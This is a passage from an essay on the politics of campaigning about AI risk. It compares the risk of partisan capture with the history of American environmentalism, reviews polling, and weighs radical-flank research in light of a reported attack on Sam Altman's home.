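Allies also signal which political side a cause is on. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied this in American environmentalism in *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024). Protecting the environment now divides Democrats from Republicans more sharply than almost any other issue, and far more than it divides parties in most other rich countries. This divide was not inevitable. President Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and the Senate passed that year's Clean Air Act unanimously. Another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed a stronger version in 1990.

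The gap opened mainly after that. In Heninger's account, people on both sides made choices that widened it. Environmental organisations worked more and more closely with Democrats, while industries that expected to lose from climate policy found allies among conservative think tanks and Republican politicians. Such choices reinforce each other. Once voters see prominent Democrats championing a cause and prominent Republicans attacking it, many adopt their own party's view. Republican politicians who support the cause then risk losing their primaries, so fewer support it, and campaigners have even less reason to approach the party.

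Frequent changes in American climate policy show the drawback. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. This weakens the claim that public backing protects a policy from reversal, since backing from half the public may protect it only until the next election.

Americans have not divided nearly as far over AI. Eom and colleagues found the parties almost equally worried about AI in October 2025, and AP-NORC found them 22 points apart on the pace of AI a year later. Between those two polls, in February 2026, the Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters for the Declaration. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters preferred AI with humans in charge and strong accountability to fast progress with few rules, a gap of 16 points.

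Differences between the pollsters' questions may explain why the gap seems to widen from poll to poll. The institute's question was rather lopsided, setting child protection and privacy against fast progress and light rules. Nobody has published results for the same question often enough to show a trend. The safest reading is that majorities in both parties want restraint and that Democrats want it more.

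The organisations are dividing along party lines faster than the voters are. Sanders leads the effort to ban superintelligence in Congress, and the only politicians quoted on Irreplaceable's walkout page were Sanders and a Democratic senator. Progressive organisers run the Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that supports regulation with money from unions and technology workers. Blavity reported that one of its leaders described the aim as stopping an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector". A Republican who fears superintelligence would find it hard to join a group with that aim.

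Some conservatives have taken up the cause in their own way. Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn led the fight to save state AI laws in 2025. In March 2026, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on harm from AI companions. Felix De Simone, organising director of PauseAI's American branch, wants to avoid the fate of climate policy "at all costs". The branch admits anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, whatever their reason for worrying about AI.

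Critics on the right have also made the charge that Leicht predicted. Eastman's (2026) article for a conservative website about September's protests, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, put "protests" in quotation marks. The investor Marc Andreessen has blamed "unaccountable dark money" for efforts to publicise AI risk. Opponents would probably make this charge against any campaign, and nobody has shown that it made legislators discount what voters told them.

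### Violence and the radical flank

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk. Within two days, police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.

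PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people outside the AI world cheered. Transformer quotes social media users who joked about the petrol bomb or asked how to pay the suspect's bail. This complicates Leicht's fear, because the support for violence came from people with a more general grudge against billionaires, not from the group most concerned with extinction. A broad movement might also let in people who support such violence.

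Some of the damage has come from statements that opponents can quote without distorting them. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to direct its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down.

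Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It can help moderates by making them look reasonable or by drawing attention to the issue, and it can hurt them if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about moderate and radical groups campaigning on animal rights or climate change. They supported the moderate group more when the radical group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property. A radical group with extreme demands but ordinary tactics had no such effect.

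A study outside the laboratory found a similar but smaller change. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The increase was larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The researchers had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else may have caused part of the change.

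Blocking a road is very different from attacking a home. Omar Wasow, a political scientist, estimated that violent protests in the United States in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 percentage points, while nonviolent ones helped the Democrats. When a riot broke out in Barcelona during a survey in 2014, Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza found that support for the Spanish protest movement 15-M fell by about 12 points. Support fell most among people who had backed the movement only weakly, and a growing campaign depends on such people.

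These findings can be reconciled, because Simpson's participants read about two clearly separate groups, while the people in Barcelona were judging a whole movement with no clear borders. Friends of the Earth, too, had a name and history clearly distinct from Just Stop Oil's. Leicht argues that moderates benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals, and he doubts that AI safety groups with shared donors could manage this. Nobody has measured how the attack on Altman's home affected support for PauseAI. Tens of thousands of people joined its British branch five months later, so the attack cannot have put everyone off, but they lived in another country and had much more recent news to react to.

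### Which practices have evidence behind them

Showing people a campaign's original text may not undo the slant that its message picks up in retelling. In Jagiello and Hills's retelling chains, messages stayed about as negative after someone saw the original documents again. If all the partners in a coalition link to one page, readers can check what the campaign demands, but nobody has tested whether this keeps the message intact. Wouters and Walgrave found that Belgian politicians took protesters more seriously when they were united, but their experiment measured persuasion, not whether the politicians understood the demand.

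Research on climate offers decent support for recruiting messengers from both parties. In a 2018 study, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs showed Americans corrections of false claims about climate science. The corrections worked best when they came from Republican politicians, who had no partisan reason to make them. By that logic, Bannon's signature on a demand should persuade more people than another environmental group's, at least among Republicans. It might also repel progressives, and no one has tested this on AI.

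The evidence for keeping a visible distance from violence is mixed but useful. The flank experiments suggest that moderates gain support when the public sees two separate groups, and the studies of real violence suggest that a movement loses support when it isn't clearly separate from violent groups. A prompt condemnation with checkable facts, like PauseAI's, should help make that separation clear, but researchers have not compared movements that issued such statements with those that stayed silent.

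PauseAI accepts supporters with any motive but insists on one solution, and the case for this rule rests on example. The nuclear freeze movement worked that way and grew enormously, yet Congress still made the word "freeze" meaningless. The main evidence for Leicht's alternative of many narrow groups is Encode, but a narrow group can win a law on images of children without limiting frontier AI.

Allies can also support each other's demands without merging them. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. It then helped to lead a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI law, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The Future of Life Institute signed the letter in May. Each document kept its own purpose, so neither side had to combine a ban on superintelligence and a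 list of workplace rights in one message. We won't know whether the unions would use their political influence to push for the ban, or whether the Future of Life Institute would do the same for workplace rights, until Congress offers one without the other.
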